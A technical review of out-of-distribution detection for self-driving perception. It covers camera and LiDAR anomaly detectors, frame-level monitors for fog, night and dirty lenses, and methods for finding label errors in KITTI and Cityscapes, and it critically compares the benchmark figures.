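A harder test is to train a detector in one country and test it in another, as in ISSU's cross-domain test. When Cityscapes replaced the Indian training data, RbA's FPR95 on single images from ISSU's anomaly test rose from 3.9% to 80.7%, while SAFe's fell slightly, from 17.7% to 16.9%. RbA still had the higher AP in both cases, 56.4% against 32.1% after the change, so it ranks its most suspicious pixels better but needs a very low threshold to find the last few unknown ones. On the obstacle test, SAFe was clearly better after the change, with an AP of 93.8% against RbA's 76.1% and an FPR95 of 1.7% against 68.9%.

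SAFe loses more accuracy on known classes than RbA when both detectors are trained on Indian street scenes. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, SAFe's mean IoU on known classes dropped from 64.5% to 23.7%, while RbA's dropped from 72.9% to 67.8%.

### Real-time PixOOD

de Martino and colleagues set out to make PixOOD process at least 25 frames per second on the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to build into a vehicle. They replaced the large version of DINOv2 with the small one and reduced the images to 640 pixels on the longer side. That still gave only 4.3 frames per second, because the last stage, which computes the likelihood ratios and ranks, ran on the main processor one class at a time.

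Moving this stage to the graphics processor cut the time per frame from 235 to 62 milliseconds and changed AP by less than 0.15%. For the final version, they calculated the scores in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 points for each class, so the vehicle only looks up a value and interpolates. They then compiled the whole pipeline for the hardware to run in 16-bit precision. The time fell to 13 milliseconds, or 75 frames per second, and energy use on the graphics processor fell from 1.80 to 0.44 joules per frame. A desktop graphics card reached 182 frames per second. These times leave out loading and normalising the image.

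The accuracy figures and the top speeds come from different settings. At the full resolution of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the small model had an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8% on the road region of Lost and Found, close to published results for the large one. The top speeds are for images 640 pixels wide and a model trained on railway scenes. A patch 14 pixels wide in the reduced image covers about 45 pixels of the original, enough to contain a small obstacle and a good deal of road around it.

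Reducing the image width made detection less accurate on a benchmark with artificial obstacles on railway tracks. Between 896 and 640 pixels, AP fell from 46.8% to 39.5% and FPR95 rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. The Orin still processed 35 frames per second at 896 pixels, so that width looks like the better compromise. Newer features from DINOv3, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, did not help, and AP with them fell from 56.8% at 1,792 pixels to 10.6% at 640.

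### Scoring the road or the whole frame

The Lost and Found results above count only pixels in the road region. De Martino and colleagues also scored every pixel in the same images with the same detector:

| Features | Road region, AP / FPR95 | Whole frame, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5% / 1.8% | 0.2% / 70.5% |
| DINOv3 | 78.9% / 14.6% | 0.3% / 62.1% |

If the DINOv2 version were set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it would also wrongly flag 70% of all familiar pixels in the frame. De Martino and colleagues conclude that scoring only the road area overstates how well detectors would work in real use.

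The whole-frame result is probably a little too pessimistic. Lost and Found labels only the road and the obstacles on it, so every other pixel counts as familiar, even if it shows a bench or another object without a Cityscapes class. But such objects cannot fill most of a street scene, and PixOOD shows the same weakness on data with better labels. Its FPR95 is 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, which ignores everything off the road, and 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21, which also scores areas off the road. On single images from ISSU, with Indian training data, its FPR95 is 4.3% for obstacles and 39.4% for anomalies.

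Road-only scoring makes sense if the vehicle uses a separate network to find the road and ignores alarms elsewhere. But a vehicle has to estimate the road region, while the benchmark takes it from human labels, which include the area under the obstacle. If the road network leaves a crate out of the road region, the vehicle ignores any alarm on the crate. A deer on the verge is also outside the region until it steps onto the road. Developers should therefore report both scores, and calculate the road-only score using the region their own network predicts.

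### What sparse points change

A LiDAR scan records the position and strength of each reflection but no colour, so a detector has to rely mainly on shape. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of the distance. An object that returns 45 points at 10 metres returns about five at 30 metres and two at 50, too few to show a shape.

The number of LiDAR points per familiar class can also vary by several orders of magnitude (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*). A score that treats all classes alike tends to fit the common ones and fail on the rare ones.

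Outlier exposure is also harder with LiDAR scans. A developer can paste a sofa into a street image and get a usable training example, but a sofa added to a scan needs the right number of points for its distance and should hide whatever stands behind it. It is easier to treat points from a dataset's catch-all classes as unknown objects, but these classes mostly contain bins, parking meters and lamps. Li and colleagues found that a detector trained only on such points had an AP of 2.1% on STU's validation scans.

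### Boxes in nuScenes

A common benchmark for object detectors, which draw boxes rather than classify every point, comes from nuScenes. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that the same team introduced in 2024. The unknown objects come from nine classes that normally don't count in nuScenes, and the team trains only on scenes without them. A small added module scores each box from the base detector, CenterPoint, which stays unchanged. CenterPoint therefore keeps its accuracy, but an unknown object that gets no box gets no score.

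FPR95 here is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold keeps 95% of the familiar ones, which is the opposite of its meaning in the camera benchmarks. An FPR95 of 40% means the detector misses 40% of the unknown objects among the scored boxes while wrongly rejecting 5% of the familiar ones.

The 2024 method creates stand-ins for unfamiliar objects by randomly stretching or shrinking familiar ones, for example shrinking a car to the size of a suitcase, and trains a small classifier to recognise these stand-ins. Kösel and colleagues now say that the method struggles with objects that differ greatly from the familiar ones.

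ALOOD replaces the stand-ins with language. During training, it turns each labelled object into a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes adding its position, size and orientation. CLIP's text encoder converts the sentence into a vector. A small module learns to convert the LiDAR features of the object, together with its box and a little information about the whole scene, into a matching vector *v*. In the vehicle, ALOOD compares *v* with stored text vectors *tᵢ* for the known classes and computes

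familiarity = |*v*| · maxᵢ cos(*v*, *tᵢ*).

A low value means no known class describes the object well. The text vectors can be calculated in advance, so CLIP does not have to run during the drive.

With the version of CenterPoint that divides space into small cubes, ALOOD had the best AUROC, but the 2024 method had better FPR95 and better average precision for finding unknown objects. Kösel and colleagues attribute the 2024 method's better scores partly to the many small unknown objects in nuScenes, which its shrunken stand-ins imitate well. With the version that divides space into vertical columns, ALOOD did much better than the 2024 method. ALOOD's main advantages are therefore that it needs no stand-ins and works with both versions. The 2024 method is still the better choice for a developer who uses the cube version and cares most about missed objects.

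### Raised patches of road as stand-ins

Li and colleagues create stand-ins for unfamiliar objects from road points. Their program picks a random patch of these points and covers it with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics to make natural-looking surfaces. It lifts the points where the noise is strongest, keeps the largest connected cluster and labels it unknown. The network learns from bumps of many shapes without data from any other source. It also trains on catch-all points, but with a target of 0.9 instead of 1 because some of them belong to ordinary things.

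The network has one set of logits for the known classes and a second set of equal size for unknown objects. Li and colleagues call their score extended energy:

score = *W* · log(Σ_all exp(*fᵢ*) / Σ_known exp(*fᵢ*)).

If the exponentials add up to 100 for the known classes and 1 for the second set, the logarithm is 0.01. If the sums are swapped, it is 4.6. The factor *W*, which is at least 1, comes from the Neural Distribution Prior (NDP), the module the method is named after. The module compares a point's logits with patterns learned for each class, and is meant to correct for the difference between common and rare classes.

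The results on STU's closed test set are much better than those of the earlier baselines. The share of unknown objects found and panoptic quality (PQ) show how much the results improve for whole objects.

| Method | Training on stand-ins | AP | FPR95 | Unknown objects found | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | None | 0.95% | 81.5% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Ensemble of three | None | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
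| Void classifier | Catch-all points | 3.9% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 6.9% |
| NDP with energy | Raised road and catch-all points | 53.8% | 3.7% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| NDP with extended energy | Raised road and catch-all points | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 25.0% |

The best version has more than ten times the AP of the ensemble, but it finds only about a quarter of the unknown objects, no more than the highest logit does. The improvement is in the number of false alarms. The figures imply about 1.5 false objects for every real one found, compared with about 12 for the ensemble and 90 for the highest logit. Li and colleagues describe the result as ten times the previous best, but they leave out an earlier STU method from their own group, which also used energy scores and artificial stand-ins.

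Most of the gain seems to come from the raised road rather than the NDP. On the validation scans, the full method had an average precision (AP) of 74.2%. AP was still 58.7% without the NDP and 67.1% without the catch-all points. When Li and colleagues treated both the catch-all points and the raised road as certain examples of unknown objects, AP fell to 11.0%.

The objection to outlier exposure therefore applies here too. STU's unknown objects are mostly low things lying on the road, and bumps in the road closely resemble them. The test results give little evidence of how well the method would detect an animal on long legs or a load hanging from a lorry. Even within STU, the method generalises imperfectly. It found 50.5% of the unknown objects in the validation scans, about twice the share it found in the test scans.

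The method still recognises familiar things. On STU's validation data, its panoptic quality for known classes was 52.4%, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary network and 27.0% for the void classifier.

### What each sensor misses

The best AP is 95.5% for cameras, on RoadObstacle21, and 61.3% for LiDAR, on STU. The scores are not a direct comparison of the sensors, because the datasets contain different objects at different distances and camera detectors benefit from larger pretrained models than any of the LiDAR methods above use.

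Camera detectors react to appearance, so they raise false alarms on drawings, unusual asphalt and distant mountains. They are likely to miss things that look like their surroundings, such as a grey plate on a grey road, and things much smaller than an image patch. LARAD's AP is 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, where the objects are large, and 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the many very small, isolated obstacles in that dataset.

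LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness matters less, and it measures height directly, so a drawing on the road has no shape to detect. LiDAR detectors mostly miss objects that return few points because they are small, far away or partly hidden. Flat objects, such as a sheet of cardboard, are probably difficult too because they rise only slightly above the road. A network without OOD training can fail even on large objects. In one example from Li and colleagues, such a network labelled an armchair as road.

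Using both sensors helps most if they miss different objects. An upright grey plate may be obvious in a scan, and brightly coloured cardboard in an image, but both sensors could miss a small, dark object 60 metres ahead at night. STU and DriveOSS contain camera images and LiDAR scans of the same unknown objects, so a developer can run a detector on each and count the objects that neither finds.

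## Recognising unfamiliar conditions in a whole scene

Fog, darkness, glare, a dirty lens or a new city changes most of a camera image. A frame-level monitor gives the whole image a single out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and if the score is too high, the vehicle can slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over to a driver.

Detectors of unknown objects can miss such changes because they look for a region that differs from the rest of the street, and in thick fog there may be no such region. The network may confidently label a grey bank of fog "sky", and a detector trained on pasted sofas has not been trained on fog. The detector may also flag pixels across the whole image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, show Mask2Anomaly raising false alarms on rainy and night-time streets. They point out that a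 pixel detector has to make far more correct decisions than a frame-level monitor. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them marks about 2,000 in every ordinary frame.

Keser and colleagues also argue that a shift in one part of an image makes undetected shifts elsewhere likely, so the vehicle should treat the whole image as suspect. The argument is convincing for fog, but much less so for a mattress on a clear day.

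### Fitting a density to ordinary frames

Keser and colleagues built a monitor that works separately from the perception network, so a developer can use it even if a supplier gives no access to the network's internals. A large pretrained vision model first converts every Cityscapes training image into a vector of 512 to 1,536 numbers. The developer then models how these vectors are distributed, which needs no labels. In the vehicle, the same vision model converts each new frame into a vector, and the monitor raises an alarm if that vector lies where training vectors are rare. The developer needs a few familiar and a few unfamiliar frames to set the alarm threshold.

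Keser and colleagues compared five such descriptions. The simplest is the cosine similarity between *f* and the mean training vector. Another averages the similarity to every training vector, which they call too slow for real-time use. It is also unnecessary if the vectors have unit length, because averaging the dot products gives the same ranking as one dot product with the average vector. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary with most of the training vectors on one side.

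The other two estimate a density. A Gaussian mixture model adds up *K* bell-shaped clusters,

*p*(*f*) = Σₖ *πₖ* N(*f*; *μₖ*, *Cₖ*),

where *πₖ* is the weight of cluster *k*, *μₖ* its centre and *Cₖ* its covariance matrix. Keser and colleagues chose *K* with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The penalty matters here. With 1,024 features, a single cluster has over 500,000 parameters, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images.

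A normalizing flow, which SAFe also uses, can fit more complicated shapes. It converts *f* into a vector *g*(*f*) in several steps, each of which leaves half of the numbers, *x*₁, unchanged and uses them to stretch and move the other half:

*y*₂ = *x*₂ · exp(*s*(*x*₁)) + *t*(*x*₁),

where small neural networks compute *s* and *t*. The log density of *f* is the log density of *g*(*f*) under a standard normal distribution plus the sum of all the *s* values, which corrects for the stretching.

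### Nineteen encoders and twelve kinds of shift

Keser and colleagues tested 19 versions of four pretrained models: CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, and Grounding DINO. In most tests, the familiar frames came from the Cityscapes validation set. The unfamiliar frames included Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, raindrops, lens flare or painted-in objects, as well as real recordings from other datasets. To test real weather, they used ACDC, a dataset of 4,006 street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each with a clear-weather image from the same place. In those tests, they fitted the monitor to clear-weather ACDC images.

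Here, as in the nuScenes box benchmark, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar frames that the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. This is the reverse of its usual meaning. The table gives this share for three of the models, each in one large version and with a normalizing flow.

| Unfamiliar frames | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 16% | 37% | 46% |
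| Painted-in objects | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

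Grounding DINO does best overall, but it misses about a third of the frames in light fog and in real rain. The ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads after a shower, while the synthetic ones show drops on the lens, so the monitor seems to detect a disturbed view more easily than a wet street.

DINOv2 does badly at recognising unfamiliar weather, although it supplies the features for several of the best detectors of unknown objects. This is probably because its features describe a car similarly in sun and in fog, which makes the car easier to recognise but the fog harder to detect. Its training images also included Cityscapes and ACDC, so it had already been trained on bad weather on these streets.

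The density model matters as much as the encoder. With Grounding DINO, similarity to the mean vector missed 82% of the frames with painted-in objects and the Gaussian mixture missed 58%, compared with 2% for the flow. But for night scenes with CLIP, the flow missed 23% and the simple average similarity missed 9%. Of the 95 combinations of encoder and description, the paper highlights those that did best on the test frames. A developer has to choose one before seeing the unfamiliar conditions, so the best figures are somewhat optimistic.

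The paper also compares the monitor with scores computed from a segmentation network, DeepLabV3+. Energy had an AUROC of 49% on heavy fog, no better than guessing, and entropy had 64%. GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, did far better. It missed 6% of the foggy frames and none of the rainy ones, nearly matching Grounding DINO, but it missed 94% of the frames with painted-in objects.

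Keser and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models clearly outperform ordinary ones. Their results support this for unknown objects, but the results for weather depend on the network. When a Gaussian mixture used features from ResNet-50, it missed 28% of the frames in heavy fog if the network had ordinary ImageNet training and 47% if it had CLIP training. In synthetic rain, it missed 23% and 43% respectively.

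It is less clear what the monitor reacts to in the real recordings. Lost and Found differs from Cityscapes in its streets as well as its strange objects, and an object that fills a thousandth of the image is unlikely to change the whole frame's vector much. To separate the two effects, the test would need frames of the same streets without the objects. The perfect scores on Indian streets may also be partly due to the camera.

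On a server graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed 16 full-resolution frames per second and the smaller one processed 27. Keser and colleagues suggest checking every few frames, which seems reasonable for weather because fog does not form or clear within a tenth of a second.

### Generated weather and damaged pixels

A benchmark presented in April 2026 at AST, a conference on automated software testing, compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors came from four families. One measures an image's distance from the training features, and another uses the density of those features. A third checks how well an autoencoder rebuilds the image, and the fourth uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. A program created the unfamiliar images using three weather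 effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a network.

The distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent, with the density-based ones close behind. The other two families varied more from one condition to the next. This fits the results of Keser and colleagues, whose autoencoders missed more than half of the unfamiliar frames in every setting on Lost and Found and synthetic rain. But results on adversarial attacks are weak evidence of how a detector will handle fog, because an attack requires someone to tamper with the image. A detector may also recognise generated weather by traces of the program that made it.

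*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tested OOD detectors under ageing image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every method. Changing a single pixel, as happens when a sensor slowly degrades, could noticeably change a detector's performance, even though one dead pixel hardly affects what a driver could see in the image. A monitor's false-alarm rate may therefore change over the life of the vehicle, so developers should test it on slightly aged cameras as well as new ones.

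### One damaged camera out of six

Many vehicles combine images from several cameras into one three-dimensional map. In *OCCUQ*, Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) add a monitor to SurroundOcc, a network that builds such a map. SurroundOcc divides the space around the vehicle into half-metre cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether each one is empty or, if not, which class of object fills it. The map covers 100 by 100 metres and has 640,000 voxels. The images come from six cameras in the nuScenes dataset.

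Heidrich and colleagues replaced the last part of the network with layers designed so that large changes in the input remain visible in the features and trivial ones are not amplified. They then ran the training data through the network once and fitted one Gaussian per class to the voxel features. A voxel is treated as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under these Gaussians, and the mean over all voxels gives the score for the scene.

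They tested the score with five kinds of camera corruption, including snow, fog, motion blur and missing cameras, each at three severity levels. In a second test, they corrupted only the front camera. The table gives averages over all corruptions.

| Score | Whole scene, AUROC / FPR95 | Front camera only, AUROC / FPR95 | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.4% / 87.7% | 50.2% / 95.7% | 0.42 s |
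| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 63.0% / 87.4% | 51.2% / 94.5% | 2.11 s |
| Ensemble of five | 69.6% / 74.9% | 55.3% / 94.2% | 2.11 s |
| OCCUQ | 80.2% / 56.4% | 57.8% / 93.6% | 0.45 s |

OCCUQ is clearly the best score for whole scenes and adds only 0.03 seconds. In heavy snow it separated the corrupted scenes almost completely from the clean ones. But an FPR95 of 56.4% is still too high for a useful alarm, and the result for a single camera is close to the 95% that guessing would give. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method "effectively identifies corrupted data samples at both scene and region levels". The single-camera result may be weak because SurroundOcc mixes the features of neighbouring voxels, which could spread the damage too thinly to detect. A developer who wants to know which camera has failed would probably do better to check each image before the network combines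 them.

Using the coarsest of four voxel grids reduced AUROC for whole scenes from 80.2% to 58.0%. Heidrich and colleagues suggest that small voxels give a more accurate density because their contents are less mixed.

### When an unfamiliar scene is still easy

An unfamiliar scene does not necessarily cause an error. The Cityscapes network, for example, did better on cloudy days. The AST benchmark counts an image as unfamiliar if the program altered it, even if the alteration does not cause a wrong driving decision.

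Keser and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ on German streets, ran it on Indian ones, and discarded the Indian frames with the lowest density. With a ResNet-50 inside the network, mean IoU rose from 43.6% on all frames to 44.7%, 46.9% and 49.4% as they kept the top 75%, 50% and 25%. Two other versions of the network improved by about four to five points. The network therefore does make more errors on low-density frames, but a gain of less than six points is too small to justify discarding three quarters of them all. Keser and colleagues also didn't test whether ranking the frames by the network's own entropy would have worked as well.

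This experiment needed a much looser threshold than the detection tests because, at the threshold that accepts 95% of German frames, the monitor rejects almost every Indian frame. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that discarding frames assumes a perfectly reliable backup driver.

Heidrich and colleagues report accuracy as well as detection. Corruption lowered the mean IoU of their occupancy network from 21.0% to 14.1%, but this average doesn't show whether the scenes with the highest uncertainty scores had the most errors. Their calibration test comes closer to showing this. They used each scene's score to adjust the temperature that divides the logits, rather than to reject the scene. This cut the calibration error on corrupted scenes to 1.7%, compared with 3.5% for a fixed temperature. The printed formula multiplies the usual temperature by the difference between the scene's uncertainty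 and the training average. That gives zero for a scene with average uncertainty, so the formula presumably leaves out a term.

A network can also learn to detect its own errors in a new place, as Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) show in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*. They take unlabelled images from the new place, alter each one in two ways, and compare the predictions for every pixel. A prediction is probably right if both versions get the same class, and probably wrong otherwise. The network learns to place the features of doubtful pixels far from those typical of any known class, so that a distance threshold can mark such pixels as uncertain in the vehicle.

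Williams and colleagues tested the method on over 700 labelled images from three settings, ranging from dense city streets to off-road tracks. In the hardest setting, it beat other uncertainty and OOD methods by up to 10.7% in AUROC. It is weak against consistent mistakes. If the network labels a mattress "road" in both versions, the method learns to treat that label as reliable. It also needs images from the new place in advance, which a developer may have for a new city but not for a sudden sandstorm.

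Another approach is to predict the detector's accuracy on each frame directly. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for LiDAR detectors, describes earlier work that does this using the detector's internal features. It objects that a predicted accuracy does not determine when to raise an alarm. It also criticises earlier monitors for judging each frame in isolation, although a problem that lasts ten seconds usually matters more than one that lasts a single frame.

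### What to record for each test frame

A test that only labels frames "familiar" or "unfamiliar" cannot distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. The developer also needs the perception network's errors on the same frames, such as missed pedestrians or wrongly labelled road, and ideally its errors on a clear view of the same place. ACDC allows this comparison for weather, though only a rough one because the traffic differs between the two images.

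Paired images are harder to collect for dirty lenses. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a moving vehicle cannot record the same view through both a clean lens and a soiled one, so engineers at the supplier Valeo used a GAN to add dirt to clean images. Two cameras side by side can record nearly the same view, and one earlier team let water drip onto only one of them. *SoilingNet* (2019), which presents Valeo's dataset and detector for dirty lenses, objects that real raindrops hit the lens much harder than dripping water does. A few real soiled recordings are therefore still necessary, even without clean counterparts.

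The record should also give the cause, strength and extent of the change. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) criticises image-quality scores for reducing these to one number that does not measure the risk to perception. Mud over a tenth of the lens may be harmless if it hides only sky but dangerous if it hides a crossing. The cause matters because the vehicle can wash off mud but cannot clear fog. A complete entry for one frame might state that fog limits visibility to 80 metres in all six cameras, that the ODD includes such fog but the training data do not, and that the detector missed a pedestrian at 40 metres whom it found in clear weather. The entry should also identify the drive, because 500 frames from one foggy morning are not independent tests.

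Real data of this kind are scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets listed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), has only 101 images. That paper also points out that AP does not measure how many objects a detector misses at the threshold the vehicle uses. A developer who records errors for each frame can calculate this number for each kind of weather, along with the share of frames that the monitor rejected even though the network made no mistake.

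## Finding wrong labels in driving datasets

Testing a method for finding label errors requires a dataset whose errors are already known. The largest such test for driving comes from the re-annotation of KITTI and Cityscapes by Penquitt and colleagues. Crowd workers went through every image three times and put a point on anything that might belong to a given class. Other workers then drew a box around each point, and each box received at least 11 judgements of its class. The whole project, which covered four datasets, took 5,000 hours of work at €4.50 an hour.

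An object counts as missing from the original labels if its IoU with every original box is at most 10%. If its highest IoU is between 10% and 50%, the original box counts as misplaced. A class label counts as wrong only if the IoU is above 70%, so that the two boxes clearly mark the same object.

### How many labels are wrong

The table leaves out KITTI's "don't care" regions, which the earlier counts included. For Cityscapes, it covers only the 500 validation images, because annotators of the training images saw the original boxes and only added what was missing. All counts require that at least half of the judgements agree.

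| Dataset and type of error | Any height | At least 25 pixels | At least 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, missing | 6,650 | 1,865 | 545 |
| KITTI, misplaced box | 6,698 | 4,517 | 2,301 |
| KITTI, wrong class | 1,021 | 961 | 704 |
| Cityscapes validation, missing | 1,242 | 1,002 | 582 |
| Cityscapes validation, misplaced box | 1,255 | 1,035 | 698 |
| Cityscapes validation, wrong class | 64 | 64 | 55 |

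Counted this way, missing objects are only about as common as misplaced boxes in both datasets, and they are rarer among objects at least 40 pixels high. They lead in the Cityscapes totals only because of the training images, where nobody redrew the existing boxes. Relative to the 39,597 original KITTI labels, each of these two main errors comes to about 17%. For the Cityscapes validation images, the figure is about 12%.

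Size matters most for missing objects. Raising the minimum height to 40 pixels removes 92% of the missing objects on KITTI but only 31% of the wrong class labels. A person 20 pixels high is easy to overlook, whereas annotators confuse vans with cars at any distance.

Some of these apparent errors are differences in labelling rules. Cityscapes lets annotators mark a rack of bicycles as one group, and the re-annotation left those groups out of the comparison. The number of labelled bicycles in the validation images rose from 1,175 to 1,872, but a group label already covered some of the added bicycles.

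The corrected labels have errors too. Experts searched 600 KITTI images for every visible object and found that the original labels missed 41.5% of them, again counting "don't care" regions, while the corrected labels missed 11.6%. On Cityscapes the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%. The re-annotation also dropped some valid original boxes. Reviewers checked 454 Cityscapes boxes that appeared only in the original labels and accepted 53% of them.

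### What the corrections do to detector scores

All six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested scored higher on the corrected Cityscapes labels, but by different amounts. Grounding DINO gained 9.6 points of AP. RT-DETR-L, which was trained on Cityscapes, gained 4.3 and fell from first place to third. The paper calls the rankings "largely stable", which is hard to reconcile with RT-DETR-L's drop or with the reordering on KITTI.

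The "don't care" regions are only one cause of the trained detectors' collapse on KITTI. Those regions mostly hold small, distant objects, yet YOLOv8-L's AP also fell for large objects, from 77.5 to 41.9. Grounding DINO, which was not trained on KITTI, rose from 36.2 to 67.5 on the same large objects. The two sets of annotators probably drew boxes by different rules, for instance around a whole car or only its visible part, and YOLOv8-L had learned the earlier annotators' rule.

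Results from training on the corrected labels support this. On KITTI, this training raised the AP of three detectors by 28 to 34 points on corrected test labels and lowered it by 36 to 44 points on the original ones. On Cityscapes, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +1.5 points. A higher score on corrected labels can therefore mean that a detector finds more objects, or only that its training and test labels now follow the same rules, and correcting the test set alone does not separate these two effects.

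### Class labels, segments and boxes

The earlier methods all compare the labels with a trained network's predictions. They differ in what they compare and in how they determine whether a disagreement means the label is wrong.

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, deals with class labels only. The developer splits the data into parts and trains a network on all but one of them. The network then predicts the part it has not learned from, and the developer repeats this until every example has such a prediction. Next comes a threshold for each class *j*,

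*tⱼ* = average predicted probability of *j* among examples labelled *j*.

An example labelled *i* counts as a probable *j* if its predicted probability for *j* is at least *tⱼ*. If several classes qualify, the most probable one is used. The examples are then counted in a table of given labels against probable true labels, and the scaled counts give an estimate of how often each confusion occurs. Examples off the table's diagonal are suspected label errors.

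Setting a separate threshold for each class corrects for the network's lower confidence in some classes. Suppose the threshold is 90% for cars and 60% for vans, because the network rarely has high confidence in vans. An object labelled "car" with probabilities of 65% for van and 35% for car counts as a probable van. An object labelled "van" with 65% for car doesn't count as a probable car, because 65% is below the threshold for cars.

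*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2023) points out that confident learning assumes mistakes depend on the classes involved and not on the particular image. This assumption is doubtful in road scenes, because annotators confuse vans with cars far more often at a distance than up close. A larger limitation for driving is that confident learning cannot find objects that annotators failed to label, because these have no row in the table.

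Rottmann and Reese (2023) searched for objects missing from semantic segmentation labels by flagging predicted components that are absent from the label map, such as a person-shaped patch of 400 pixels in an area labelled "building". Most of these candidates are mistakes by the network, so a second, small model uses the network's uncertainty over each patch to estimate whether the prediction is right. Reviewers see only the patches that this model rates as likely to be right.

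This second step roughly halves the number of false suspicions. In a later test on known errors in Cityscapes, reviewing every unmatched component would have meant checking 8,462 false suspicions to find 294 real errors. With the uncertainty estimate, there were 4,038 false suspicions for 274 real errors. The method starts from the network's predictions, so it cannot find labels for objects that do not exist.

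Schubert and colleagues rank boxes by the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their method needs a two-stage detector. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and its second stage refines each box and assigns a class. Both stages have a loss for classification and a loss for the position of the box, and the score is the sum of all four:

score = (class loss + box loss)₁ + (class loss + box loss)₂.

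Each type of label error raises a different term of the loss. If the first stage assigns a 98% probability to an object being in a region that has no label, its class loss is −log 0.02, or 3.9. If a box is labelled "car" and the second stage assigns that class a 3% probability, the loss is −log 0.03, or 3.5, whereas a correct label with a 95% probability gives a loss of 0.05. A misplaced box raises the box losses. The detector usually proposes no box for an invented label, so the method adds the labelled boxes to the proposals and scores them too.

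Schubert and colleagues tested the ranking on clear daytime images from BDD100K, to which they had added equal numbers of four label errors: deleted boxes, wrong classes, shifted boxes and invented boxes. The ranking found all four kinds efficiently and beat four simpler methods. The researchers also reviewed 200 top-ranked proposals from each of several public datasets, and up to 71.5% of the proposals per dataset were real errors. That is a good yield for reviewers, but the review didn't measure how many errors the method missed.

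### Training a network on deliberate mistakes

The methods so far infer label errors from a network built for another task. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) instead train a network specifically to find these errors. A program goes through the labels and, with a probability of 20% for each object, deletes the object, gives it a different class at random, or adds an invented object elsewhere. The program records these changes, and the network learns to predict them.

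The network receives four layers of input: the camera image, the damaged label map, the prediction of an ordinary segmentation network, and a map of where the last two differ. It outputs a mask for every suspected error. Repeating the damage ten times with different random choices gives the network more varied training examples. After training, the developer replaces the damaged labels with the dataset's actual ones, and the masks become proposals for review.

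To test this on real errors, the researchers reviewed proposed label errors in the Cityscapes validation images. They confirmed 228 errors with Rottmann and Reese's method and another 231 with their own method, and released all 459. The table compares the results with those for 3,106 inserted errors in the same images.

| Method | Inserted errors, recall / precision | Real errors, recall / precision |
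|---|---|---|
| Every unmatched component | 43.0% / 12.3% | 64.1% / 3.4% |
| Rottmann and Reese | 33.1% / 18.2% | 59.7% / 6.4% |
| Network trained on inserted errors | 95.8% / 40.2% | 70.4% / 6.6% |

The new network performs far better than Rottmann and Reese's method on inserted errors. It also finds 49 more real errors, but with either method a reviewer has to look at about 15 proposals for each real error. The recall figures count only errors that at least one of the two methods found, so the true recall is probably lower. The true precision may be a little higher than reported, because some "false" proposals could be real errors that nobody has confirmed.

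### Why inserted errors are easier

Much of the fall in precision comes from there being fewer real errors to find, not from their being harder to recognise. The trained network raised 4,423 false alarms in the test with inserted errors and 4,568 in the test with real ones, but there were nearly seven times as many inserted errors. Even if the network had kept its recall of 95.8% on the real errors, its precision would have been only about 9%. A test that corrupts the labels of a fifth of all objects will make the review look more productive than it is on a dataset where a few per cent are wrong.

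Recall falls because real label errors are harder to find than simulated ones. The program corrupts the labels of randomly chosen objects and, for Cityscapes, only those of 800 to 10,000 pixels. A pedestrian whose label it deletes is therefore often one that any network detects easily, while the people annotators overlook tend to be harder for a network to detect too. Random relabelling is also unrealistic, since it may label a truck as a traffic light, whereas real annotators confuse trucks with vans.

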